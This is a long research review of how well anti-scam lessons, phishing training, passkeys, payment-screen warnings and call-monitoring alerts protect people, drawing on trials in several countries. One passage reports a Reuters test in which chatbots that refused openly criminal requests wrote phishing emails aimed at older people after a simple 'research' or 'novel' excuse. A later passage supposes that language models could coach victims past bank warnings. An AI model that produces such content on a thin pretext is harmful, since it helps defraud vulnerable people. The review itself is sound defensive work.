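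A specific warning may still suit someone who keeps falling for the same kind of scam. In the seized databases, only 10% of victims had paid both a fake psychic and a fake sweepstakes or lottery. The true figure is probably higher, because the databases cover only four businesses, a small part of the scams that reach a household.

### Lessons in spotting a scam

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) describes an American trial of a lesson on the tactics behind investment fraud rather than on particular scams. Nearly 2,000 adults from a nationally representative panel watched a three-minute video, read the same information as text, or received no lesson. The lesson covered five tactics: promises of exorbitant returns, false expertise, claims that many others have already invested, urgency, and gifts that create a sense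 of obligation. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a genuine one.

People without the lesson rated the fraudulent offers 5.41 on average, slightly higher than the genuine one at 5.14. The lesson lowered the average rating of the fraudulent offers by more than two points, to about 3. It lowered the rating of the genuine offer by 0.6 points among people who read the text and by 0.3 among those who saw the video. The lesson therefore made people much warier of fraud and a little warier of investing in general.

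Six months later the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. Half of the people who had taken the lesson also received a reminder after three months, which was a complete lesson in the other format. At six months they still rated the fraudulent offers lower, including some they had not seen before. This shows only that the effect lasted three months after the second lesson, although it is sometimes described as lasting six months with a reminder. The participants only said what they would do with money and did not have to spend any.

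A Kenyan experiment measured the false alarms that anti-scam tips cause. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 people to sort 12 real text messages, eight scams and four genuine messages from banks or phone companies. Halfway through, half of the participants received the tips Kenyan companies usually give, which warn about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords.

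The tips raised the share of scams that people recognised by eight percentage points, from 69%, but lowered the share of genuine messages that they recognised by nine points, from 71%. People became more suspicious of all messages and more confident in their answers, but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. Paying people for correct answers made no real difference. The tips did not change people's trust in digital financial services.

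The tips can still be worthwhile, depending on how many messages are scams and how much harm each mistake does. If 20 messages in 100 are scams, the tips lead someone to catch 1.6 more scams and wrongly reject 7.2 more genuine messages. They are then worthwhile if missing a scam does at least 4.5 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine message. That is likely if the genuine message is a routine notice, and less likely if it is a fraud alert from the bank.

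Half of the genuine messages contained a warning sign from the tips, such as a shortened link, and these were the ones that people wrongly rejected more often after reading the tips.

In both trials, better-educated or more experienced people gained the most. The Kenyan tips helped people with education beyond secondary school and people who used many digital services. In the American trial, people with low financial literacy who had only read the text were, six months later, less worried about losing money in a fraudulent investment than similar people who had received no lesson. A campaign that relies on written lists may therefore widen the gap between people who can already protect themselves and people who can't.

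### Practising the response

*Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Uganda with 27,162 users of mobile money, a service for holding and sending money through a phone account. The training was a free audio game that works on any basic phone. Players follow a couple with a small business who encounter a call asking for a PIN, someone impersonating the mobile-money company, and a prize that is too good to be true. Players have limited time to choose a response by pressing a key, then hear what happens. The game teaches a routine called "Stop–Check–Act", which means pausing, verifying through a trusted channel, and then refusing, ending the contact or reporting it.

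Six to nine months after the training, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. The reduction came from users who had recently been scammed, while the others saved more through mobile money. Trained users overall were more likely to say that the service felt safe, so the training did not frighten people away from it.

The trial also tested text-message reminders, which raised the share of trained users who filed a fraud complaint with the regulator by 0.36 percentage points, from 0.7%. The reminders had no useful effect on people who had not played the game. Reminders apparently help people use a skill they already have. This may also explain why Burke and colleagues' reminder worked, since it went to people who had taken the first lesson.

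About 9% of Ugandan users fall victim, with an average loss of $22, so the expected loss is about $2 per user, and a 20% cut saves only 40 cents. The game is worthwhile because it costs so little. Bird and Mazer estimate that offering it nationally would cost about $30,000 a year if phone companies carried it free, and $789,000 at commercial rates, against savings of $3.5 million to $4.5 million. The estimate assumes that scammers do not respond with more attempts or new methods. Nobody has shown that a short game also prepares people for scams like those in Singapore, where fake officials take victims' savings rather than $22 in a quick phone trick.

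*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study in China, tested which kind of practice works best. The 144 participants, all aged 50 or over, were recruited through a community centre. Everyone read the same material about scams. One group then chatted with a language model playing a scammer, another tried to talk a simulated victim out of being cheated, and a third read scam conversations. A control group did nothing more. Afterwards the participants had to pick out the scammers' tactics in written cases.

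Participants who had helped a victim or faced a scammer scored higher than the control group, and the helpers also did better than those who had only read conversations. Similarly, in an earlier AARP field experiment, people who advised others against telemarketing fraud became less susceptible themselves.

The study scored people on recognising tactics, which is not the same as staying safe. Helpers met all three planned tactics in 90% of their chats, but people facing the scammer did so in only 35%, mostly because they lost interest or left early. Leaving early is the right response to a real scam. The test also contained no genuine offers, so it could not show whether people had become too suspicious, as in Kenya. When 84 participants returned after a month, the groups no longer differed. The trained groups had kept their scores and the control group had improved slightly, but with so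 few people it is unclear whether the trained groups had lost their advantage.

### Why the results differ

| Campaign or lesson | What researchers measured | Result | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message to Danish bank customers | Recorded fraud cases | No significant effect | Up to 6 months |
| Letters to US mail-fraud victims | Payments posted to scammers | One letter: no clear effect. Several mailings: 5 points fewer households paid | Up to 4 months |
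| Phone warnings to 895 US fraud victims | Response to a mock scam | Less susceptible, even to a different scam | 2 or 4 weeks |
| Short US lesson on investment fraud | Stated interest in fraudulent offers | Large drop, which lasted only with a reminder | At once and at 6 months |
| Tips for Kenyan phone users | Sorting of real text messages | More scams caught, more genuine messages rejected | At once |
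| Role-play for older people in China | Spotting of tactics in written cases | Better in two of the three roles | At once, unclear at 1 month |
| Practice game in Uganda | Money lost | 20% less | 6 to 9 months |

Much of the difference comes from who the campaign reaches. If several mailings cut the risk of paying a scammer by 18%, a sender has to reach 20 households to protect one where 28.6% would otherwise pay, but about 560 where only 1% would. An effect that is easy to measure among past victims can therefore be too small to detect among all of a bank's customers, even if the message works equally well on both.

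Whether people pay attention also matters. The phone warnings, the lessons and the game all reached people who were listening or taking part, while the Danish bank couldn't be sure that customers would read its message. That may be why short lessons do well in experiments and mass campaigns do badly in practice. Experiments that measure the effect immediately also miss most of its later decline.

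The evidence favours practice over facts, but less clearly than Bird and Mazer suggest, because the Kenyan tips and the Ugandan game differed in length, audience and what the researchers measured. The Ugandan trial allows a fairer comparison, and text messages alone had no effect there. This shows that a few messages are weaker than a game, but facts may still be useful, since American mail-fraud victims improved without any rehearsal.

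Telling people what to do is not enough either. The Danish message named the action as clearly as the Ugandan game did, and the main difference was that the Ugandans had practised it. The other trials mostly taught recognition rules or gave general warnings. No trial has compared a single conduct rule, such as "never move money to keep it safe", with a list of warning signs, so the case for conduct rules rests on reasoning about what they need in order to work, not on measured losses.

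None of the trials shows how people cope with a scam run by AI. The Danish, Kenyan and American studies of investment and mail fraud used cases or messages from before 2024, and the phone experiments are older still. In the Chinese study, a language model played the scammer and drafted the test cases, but it had to keep to a fixed list of tactics, the participants knew they were taking part in anti-fraud education, and no money was at stake. It is a matter of judgement how well the results apply to a cloned voice or a long conversation with a chatbot. Practice in ending a call will probably carry over better than tips about spotting spelling mistakes.

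### What to choose

A bank or public body with a limited budget should start with people who have already lost money to a scam, because they face the highest risk and it already has their names on file. It should contact them several times, without blaming them, and preferably through the channel that the scammers used. A single message to all customers costs little and does no obvious harm, but the organization should not count it as protection. For everyone else, a short exercise in which people practice refusing a caller is a better use of money than another leaflet. The exercise can be an audio game, and it should reach people who read poorly or have no smartphone.

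Families can do something similar for free. One person pretends to call from the bank, and the other practises hanging up and finding the bank's real number. Asking an older relative to teach a grandchild how to handle such a call may work even better, and it is less condescending than lecturing the relative.

The evidence does not establish how often people need reminders. No study has shown a reminder working for longer than three months, and the British figures suggest that the effect of advertising fades much sooner. A reminder should repeat the exercise or the lesson. Training employees and warning suspected victims during a scam raise separate problems.

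The best sign that a campaign works is that a smaller share of past victims pay scammers again than in a randomly chosen group that has not yet received the training. A campaign is failing if many people recognise its slogan but that share does not change, if customers increasingly ignore genuine messages, or if people do well in a quiz but stay on the line when a colleague makes a test call. A rise in reports alone is ambiguous, because good campaigns and growing fraud both increase reports.

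## Whether phishing training works against AI-written messages

A phishing message imitates a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link, open an attachment or type a password into a fake site. At work, it is often the first step in a payment scam. A criminal who has an employee's password can read invoices in the employee's mailbox, then write to a customer from that mailbox and ask them to pay into a new bank account.

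Employers mostly train staff through a yearly online course with videos and a quiz, and through simulated phishing tests, in which they send staff a harmless imitation of a phishing message and record who clicks. Many add embedded training, where anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining the mistake and how to spot such a message. The theory is that people learn best just after an error. Unlike most public campaigns, these tests also give researchers a record of how thousands of people treated a message they had no particular reason to think was a test.

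### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most detailed trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In 2023 the centre sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees, whom the centre had randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups saw a lesson after clicking, which was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The control group saw only an error page.

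The lessons reduced clicking only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between emails and months, Ho and colleagues estimated a relative reduction of 9.5%. The study included so many employees that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But if a criminal sends an email to ten employees, those click rates imply that training lowers the chance of at least one click only from about 77% to 72%.

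The yearly course made no visible difference. Employees took it at different times of year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished it with people who had finished it many months before. Both groups clicked on phishing links equally often. Everybody had to take the course, so the comparison can't rule out a small benefit that never fades. But earlier research found that what people learn from such courses wears off within months, and Ho and colleagues saw no sign of such a decline.

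One reason for the weak results is that few people studied the lesson. Depending on the format, people closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, although some of these may be visits where software blocked the page's timer. Over half of visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the lesson in 24%. They were as likely to complete a repeat lesson as their first one, so boredom with repeated tests is probably not the cause.

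People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email than people who were given a lesson but didn't complete it. This may only mean that careful people are more likely to complete lessons. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself helped, because people who completed a page of tips did no better than people who left it unfinished. However, the lesson takes more effort than the page, so completing it may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

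Embedded training also reaches people too late. In a typical month about 10% of staff clicked and saw a lesson, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

### Why the email matters more than the lesson

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lesson | Clicked, lesson (average of four formats) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
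| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Click rates for the most and least tempting emails differed by about 29 percentage points, 17 times the average effect of the lessons. The email about vacation policy drew four times as many clicks as the one about staff benefits, though the subjects are similar. An employer that sends a tempting email in January and a dull one in June will therefore see clicks fall sharply even if nobody has learned anything.

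Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used a scale from NIST, the US standards institute, to rate how hard phishing emails are to spot. The rating depends on how many visible warning signs an email contains and how well its subject fits the recipient's work. Among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, 7% clicked on easy emails and 15% on hard ones, which have few warning signs and a plausible subject.

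The company gave employees a lecture, or a lecture followed by exercises, before sending the test email. Neither had a significant effect on clicking or reporting. The control group had only 462 people, though, because the company had to train nearly everyone to comply with regulations. In a group that small, chance can move the click rate by almost three points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable because each group had about 6,000 people, and it showed no benefit from adding exercises to the lecture.

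### Earlier trials in Zurich

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, had already found that embedded training could backfire. A large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months and showed the lesson to a random half of those who fell for one. The half shown the lesson clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 times for the other half. They also went beyond clicking more often, for instance by entering a password (2,730 times compared with 2,155).

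Answers to a questionnaire suggest a possible reason. Of the respondents who remembered the lesson page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial with 4,554 employees that tested the lesson separately from the reminder that comes with it. Some employees who failed a test saw the usual lesson. Others received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group never learned that they had failed.

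Each employee received three test emails. Among those who failed at least one, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) entered their login details all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson (about one person) and 1.5% of those who got the warning email (about two people). These numbers are too small to estimate the effects precisely. The warning email also reduced clicking, but the lesson did not do so significantly. The researchers concluded that training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. They also found no benefit from rewarding people with chocolates for reporting the emails, or from making the training compulsory for those who failed twice.

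### Why some studies find larger effects

A small study from a Norwegian hospital had much more encouraging results, but they were inconclusive. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026) tested a short message, placed in a questionnaire, that drew attention to the conflict between knowing about phishing and clicking anyway. When the hospital later sent a phishing test, 44% of the 32 staff who had seen the message clicked, compared with 65% of the 34 whose questionnaire left it out. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a reduction of over 40 percentage points to a slight increase. Among the 753 staff who never completed the questionnaire, 53% clicked.

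The hospital's email provider had at first flagged the test message as spam, and the researchers had to arrange for it to get through. Employers commonly make such exceptions for their tests, so a click rate measures how staff respond to emails that get past the filter, not how many real attacks would succeed.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest fall in clicking. About 1,300 employees of 20 European companies each received up to ten simulated emails during 2024, and those who failed had to complete a short lesson before resuming work. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months. However, the study had no untrained group, and the emails changed from month to month. The emails' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so the change in emails could explain the whole fall.

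The researchers also emphasise that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, but this would probably have happened without any training. On average, 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If every email had that chance of fooling every employee, about 78% of those who failed at least once in ten emails would have failed only once.

Failing a phishing test may even make people more likely to fail the next one. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 tests sent to 19,341 staff at an American university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson added between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences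 makes people bolder. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study could not measure the effect of clicking without one.

Some of the disagreement also arises because studies measure different outcomes. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training, expressing the effects in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be compared. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.80. Training therefore seems to improve knowledge and attitudes more than behaviour.

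### What changes when AI writes the email

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025) tested whether popular chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. Most refused openly criminal requests but complied after a simple excuse, such as that the email was for research or a novel. The reporters then worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to send nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

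Five of the nine emails drew clicks. The test shows that emails from ordinary chatbots can fool people, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show that the chatbots' emails work better. The reporters had also picked the most promising emails from several dozen, as a criminal might. Reuters mentions that 5.8% of simulated phishing emails succeeded with the customers of Proofpoint, a security company, but those emails were different and went to employees.

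According to Reuters, an earlier study led by Heiding found that emails written by ChatGPT could be as effective as human ones at getting university students to click. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a review, reports that phishing emails that seemed to come from inside an organisation worked as well when written by a language model as when written by communications professionals.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails that drew on the targets' public social media posts as more realistic than real phishing emails from an industry archive (an average of 4.17 against 3.77) and less suspicious. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, particularly when people know they are judging phishing. The archive also contains the work of ordinary criminals, which is easier to outdo than an expert's.

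On this evidence, AI can match a skilled human writer but has not clearly surpassed one. The bigger change is that any criminal can now send emails of that quality. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites evidence that software produces personalised messages 96% faster than people do.

This removes several of the signs that training usually teaches:

- Spelling mistakes are mostly gone, though according to *SoK* AI-written messages can keep small imperfections that make them seem authentic.
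- A generic greeting such as "Dear customer" disappears when software can add the recipient's name, employer and recent activities. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious people found it.
- Urgency was already a weak sign at work. Tóth and colleagues found that urgent emails succeeded no more often than others, while those that seemed to come from a colleague or asked for help did slightly better.

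Some signs of phishing remain in AI-written messages. The sender's address and the link still have to lead somewhere the criminal controls, though checking the address won't catch a message sent from a colleague's hijacked account. Invented details can also be wrong. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about AI-written workplace emails, starts from the premise that a message fails if its details don't fit the recipient's work.

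AI turns easy emails into hard ones on the NIST scale by removing the warning signs and fitting the message more closely to the recipient's work. The difference between easy and hard emails was eight points at Rozema and Davis's company, while the benefit of training in San Diego was 1.7 points. None of the training trials described here set out to compare AI-written with human-written emails, so the conclusion that AI would overwhelm training is an inference. But nearly a third of staff fell for the email about vacation policy, with or without a lesson, and a language model can write a similar one for any employer in seconds.

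### Passkeys, warnings and reporting buttons

A passkey protects people even after a phishing message has fooled them. When someone creates one, their device generates two linked keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in a password manager. At each login, the website sends a random number, which the device signs with the private key. The device does this only for the web address where the user created the passkey. A fake site has no matching key, and the user has no password to type into it, so even a perfectly written email doesn't help a criminal log in.

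Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that hardware security keys, which work on the same principle, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site may be a better use of money than training. They did not test these tools, and they warn that the tools can be awkward to use. Password managers offer weaker protection than security keys because a user can still copy the password into a fake site by hand.

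Passkeys also have gaps. If a website still accepts a password or a texted code as a backup, a fake site can ask for that instead. Passkeys also don't protect against infected attachments or authorised payment scams, such as an email asking the accounts department to pay a supplier at a new bank account. Accounts staff still need to phone the supplier themselves to check, even if the criminal phones first with a cloned voice.

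Warnings on suspicious emails worked far better than lessons in the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues. Employees whose test emails carried a short warning clicked 1,427 times, while a group of similar size that saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. But the company put these warnings only on its test emails, so employees could learn that a warning always meant a fake. Filters also flag genuine emails, and people who see many false alarms would probably pay less attention to warnings.

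A reporting button still depends on someone noticing the fake, but one report can protect a whole organisation. In the same study, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if criminals emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes. IT staff can then delete the other copies. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for people to check. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and they reported more when told they had been right.

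Reports of phishing emails need to come quickly because some people click at once. Rozema and Davis found that a report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of the cases they examined. AI may make reports less useful. If software writes a different email to every employee, the company can't use the wording of one reported email to find the others and has to match them by link or sender instead.

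### What to choose

An employer should introduce passkeys first for email, payroll and payment systems, and switch off password login as a backup wherever it can. Next, it should add a reporting button, reply to people who use it, and make sure someone can remove a reported email from every mailbox within minutes. Training should come after these measures. If regulations require it, a brief reminder is a better use of time than a longer lesson that people close within seconds, and it should teach staff what to do with a request for money or a password rather than how to spot bad writing. For relatives, setting up passkeys on their email and bank accounts, where available, is more useful than a talk about suspicious emails.

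The click rate on simulated tests is a poor guide to whether these protections work. An employer can test the training by sending the same emails to a randomly chosen group that has not had it, then comparing the results. The protections are failing if staff regularly log in with the backup password, if the first report of a test email usually arrives after the first click, or if accounts staff change a supplier's bank details without a call. It is also a bad sign if employees stop reporting because nobody answers them.

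## Warnings given during the call or the payment

People forget much of their training before a scam arrives, but a warning during the call or on the payment screen doesn't depend on memory. It also reaches people who never took a course, and it can address the payment they are about to make instead of scams in general. In the first Zurich phishing trial, short warnings on the emails worked far better than lessons.

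People stop reading warnings they see often, and people in a hurry want to get past them. During a phone scam, the criminal is still on the line and can explain the warning away.

### Lessons from web browsers

Before banks faced the problem of habit, web users had already learned to click past browsers' certificate warnings. A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people, and 97% fell for at least one. When the browser then interrupted them with a warning they had to respond to, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning, which left the fake page open and usable.

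People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, even well-designed ones. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about what a phone app could access. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

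The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review of existing research, applies similar reasoning to British banks. It suggests that banks could warn about fewer payments, because customers who see a warning every time learn to tap through it. It also notes that some people are already committed by the time they reach the payment screen and want to get an unpleasant step over with. A warning on the marketplace or messaging app where the scam began might therefore work better than one from the bank.

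### Why buttons worked better than words

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) describes the most detailed test of payment screens, in which 8,958 British adults used an imitation banking app. Each dealt with three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was a scam. Participants earned money by paying genuine requests, and lost money if they paid the scammer or cancelled a genuine payment.

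The control group used a copy of a real bank's app with its usual warnings. The researchers tested three changes to it, alone and in combination:

- Loss warnings told customers how much money they could lose.
- Extra buttons let them cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank.
- In the risk-based version, the app asked more about the payment and displayed warnings mainly when it seemed risky.

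Interim results for 8,606 participants, in Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), give the effect of each combination.

| Version of the app | Paid the scammer | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Usual warnings, loss warnings | 18% | 51% |
| Usual warnings, buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Usual warnings, loss warnings, buttons | 8% | 37% |
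| Risk-based | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based, loss warnings | 23% | 67% |
| Risk-based, buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based, loss warnings, buttons | 6% | 49% |

Risk-based warnings alone did not reduce the share of people who paid the scammer, but adding the buttons cut it to 4%. Open Banking suggests that people may need a reminder that they can cancel, and an easy way to do it, more than they need further information about fraud. It also raises the possibility that the risk-based warnings were unconvincing.

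The buttons also stayed effective for longer than the loss warnings. Akesson and colleagues found that loss warnings cut the share of people who fell for the scam by 18% overall, but had no significant effect when the scam was the third payment. The risk-based app with buttons cut that share by 81% overall, and the buttons' effect was, if anything, stronger when the scam came last.

The buttons also put people off genuine payments. Compared with the usual app, the risk-based app with buttons lowered the share of people who paid the scammer by 18 percentage points and the share of genuine payments by seven. If a bank used it for every payment and one payment in 1,000 was a scam, it would stop 18 scams and about 7,000 genuine payments in every 100,000, or nearly 400 genuine payments for each scam. If the bank used it only on a group of payments in which one in ten was a scam, it would stop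 about 3.5 genuine payments for each scam. Fewer genuine payments would probably be lost for good, because some customers would only be postponing theirs.

The experiment probably exaggerates both effects. The instructions told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, and even with the usual app they completed only 57% of the genuine ones. Real customers presumably complete nearly all of theirs. Participants also had very little money at stake. Each £1,000 in the survey was worth £1, so the tax bill of £1,345.90 put about £1.35 at risk.

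More importantly, nobody was on the phone. A cancel button helps a customer who already has doubts, for example about buying a laptop from a stranger, but a customer who believes a police officer is protecting their savings doesn't want to cancel.

### The payment-purpose question

Many banks now ask what a payment is for. Banks in New Zealand have introduced these checks as part of a national effort against fraud. TSB may ask customers paying in a branch, by phone or online, and it chooses its warnings according to the answer. Kiwibank's *Making your payments safer* says the bank also flags anything unusual it detects about the payment. The customer can then continue or cancel, although the bank sometimes declines the payment itself. ANZ's *Payment warnings* tells customers they can go ahead if they are confident about who they are paying and why.

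That last choice is a weak point, because a deceived customer is often confident. The question about purpose is also weak because the customer's answer determines the warning. Suppose a fake official has persuaded someone to move their savings to a "safety account". An honest answer might bring up a warning about this scam, so the caller tells the victim to choose "paying a friend". The bank then displays tips about payments to friends, with no mention of police officers or safety accounts. The warning doesn't fit the victim's situation, so it is easy to dismiss. If the caller has described the screen in advance, the warning may even make the caller seem more credible.

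The way banks' warning screens work suggests that scammers could coach victims through them, and Callsign, a company that sells security technology to banks, says they do. Software could make this more common, since a language model can keep up with every bank's screens and guide each victim through them at almost no extra cost.

A bank can reduce the problem by relying less on the purpose the customer gives. Its own flag for unusual payments still works when that purpose is false, and a false purpose can itself be a clue, since few people send most of their savings to a "friend" they have never paid before. A bank can also show the same message to every customer making a risky payment, whatever purpose they chose: "If someone has told you how to answer these questions, they are trying to steal your money." The scammer can still try to explain this message away, but can't avoid it by telling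 the customer to choose a different purpose.

Banks publish little about how many people abandon a payment after a warning. NAB's *Customers abandon more than $100m in possible scam payments* (2024) describes alerts that the Australian bank displays when a payment seems suspicious or out of character. Customers abandoned more than A$100 million of payments in the first 15 months, or about A$7 million a month. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports about A$24 million a month for November and December 2024. More scams, more alerts or more Christmas shopping could each explain the increase.

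Not every abandoned payment is a prevented scam, because some customers give up on a genuine purchase and others may make the same payment later from another bank. In the example above where one payment in ten is a scam, 63 of every 81 payments that the new screens stop would be genuine. NAB's totals also leave out payments that customers made despite an alert, so they don't show what share of people stopped.

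Many customers may never read fraud warnings. In an Opinium survey for the payments company Tunic Pay, reported by The Paypers, only 33% of British adults said they read them before paying. Tunic Pay has a commercial interest in the result, but people are more likely to overstate than understate how carefully they read.

An Irish trial could help show which wording works. Gulesci (2024), in *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, registered a plan to assign 3,000 people to general tips, tips about the particular scam, a visual warning with little text, or no warning. The groups are large enough to detect a change of about 3.5 percentage points. Like the British experiment, though, the trial uses a simulated app, and no scammer urges people to ignore the warning.

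### Messages to one suspected victim

Banks and police can also contact people they already suspect of paying a scammer. These messages are right more often than general warnings, and they come from outside the conversation with the scammer. But the evidence that they work is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

In early 2026, Singapore's police and banks texted likely scam victims, relying on software that speeds up the exchange of information between them. According to the Singapore Police Force, the texts went to more than 2,100 customers and foiled over 300 scams. That is about one scam for every seven people alerted. The others may have been flagged by mistake, may have already stopped paying, or may have been victims who ignored the text.

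The Singapore police say the alerts averted S$24 million in losses but do not explain how they calculated this. They could have counted the payments that customers were about to make, the money still in their accounts, or what similar victims went on to lose, and these methods can give very different totals. The estimate works out at about S$80,000 for each scam foiled. The average reported loss in the first half of 2026 was about S$24,400 across all scams, and even scams by fake officials averaged only S$66,600. Either the alerts mostly interrupted unusually large scams, or the estimate includes money that the victims might never have sent.

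Whichever method an agency uses, it also has to account for victims who would have stopped without an alert. When there are too many alerts to send at once, it could send them in random order and compare the losses of people still waiting with the losses of people already alerted.

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, used financial intelligence to find people who were sending money to West African countries, and sent them letters warning that they might be the target of a scam. Its anti-scam service, Scamwatch, reported that the regulator posted almost 1,500 letters in the three months to October 2014, and that about 60% of recipients stopped sending money overseas for at least six weeks. The ACCC said it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

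The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* reports a larger effect, a 75% reduction in risky transfers. It is a consultancy's short summary of an Australian test of letters that presented the risk in terms of either gains or losses. The summary says the test did not establish which wording worked better, and it gives no date, sample size or comparison group. The 75% may come from a later round of letters, but the regulator's own figure of 60% is more reliable.

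Even the 60% figure may be weak evidence that the letters worked, because there was no comparison group of Australians who sent money abroad but got no letter. In the American trial with mail-fraud victims, 71% of the households that received no letter sent nothing more to a scammer in the next four months, and a single letter raised that share by only about two percentage points. Fewer of the Australians might have stopped unprompted, since they were often in long romance scams.

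A letter has advantages over a text because it may arrive when the scammer is not on the phone, and the recipient can reread it or show it to a relative. But a text is much faster, which matters when the victim is about to transfer their savings. An organisation that suspects a large loss should send both and also call, as long as the customer can verify the call by ringing the number on their bank card.

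### Software that listens to the call

Software can now follow a phone conversation and warn the person while the scammer is still talking. In South Korea, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *SCRIPTMIND* whether such warnings change what people think of the caller. They played a scripted call from a fake prosecutor to 90 people aged 20 to 59, who knew it might be genuine or a scam. The script had 40 lines in five stages. One group received no warning, and another a single alert when the caller asked for financial information. The third group repeatedly saw a prediction of what the scammer would say next, with an alert tone and the police logo. After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (an investigator) to 7 (a scammer).

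| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction of a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Request for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Notice of a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The researchers concluded that repeated predictions kept people suspicious, while a single warning made no significant difference. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second. At the last stage, the group with one warning was 1.2 points more suspicious than the group with none, and the group with predictions was 1.3 points more suspicious. In a simple comparison, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the 1.2 points only about 2% of the time. The single warning came only at the fourth stage, so an average over the whole call would hide much of its effect. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment gives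 little reason to prefer one kind of warning to the other.

The study also leaves out the scammer's response, which is what usually defeats a warning. The caller was a recording and could not react to the alert, whereas Kim and colleagues point out that a real scammer might answer a "fake prosecutor" warning by producing forged court documents. The study displayed only accurate predictions and measured suspicion rather than whether people hung up or paid. Participants were already suspicious when the call began.

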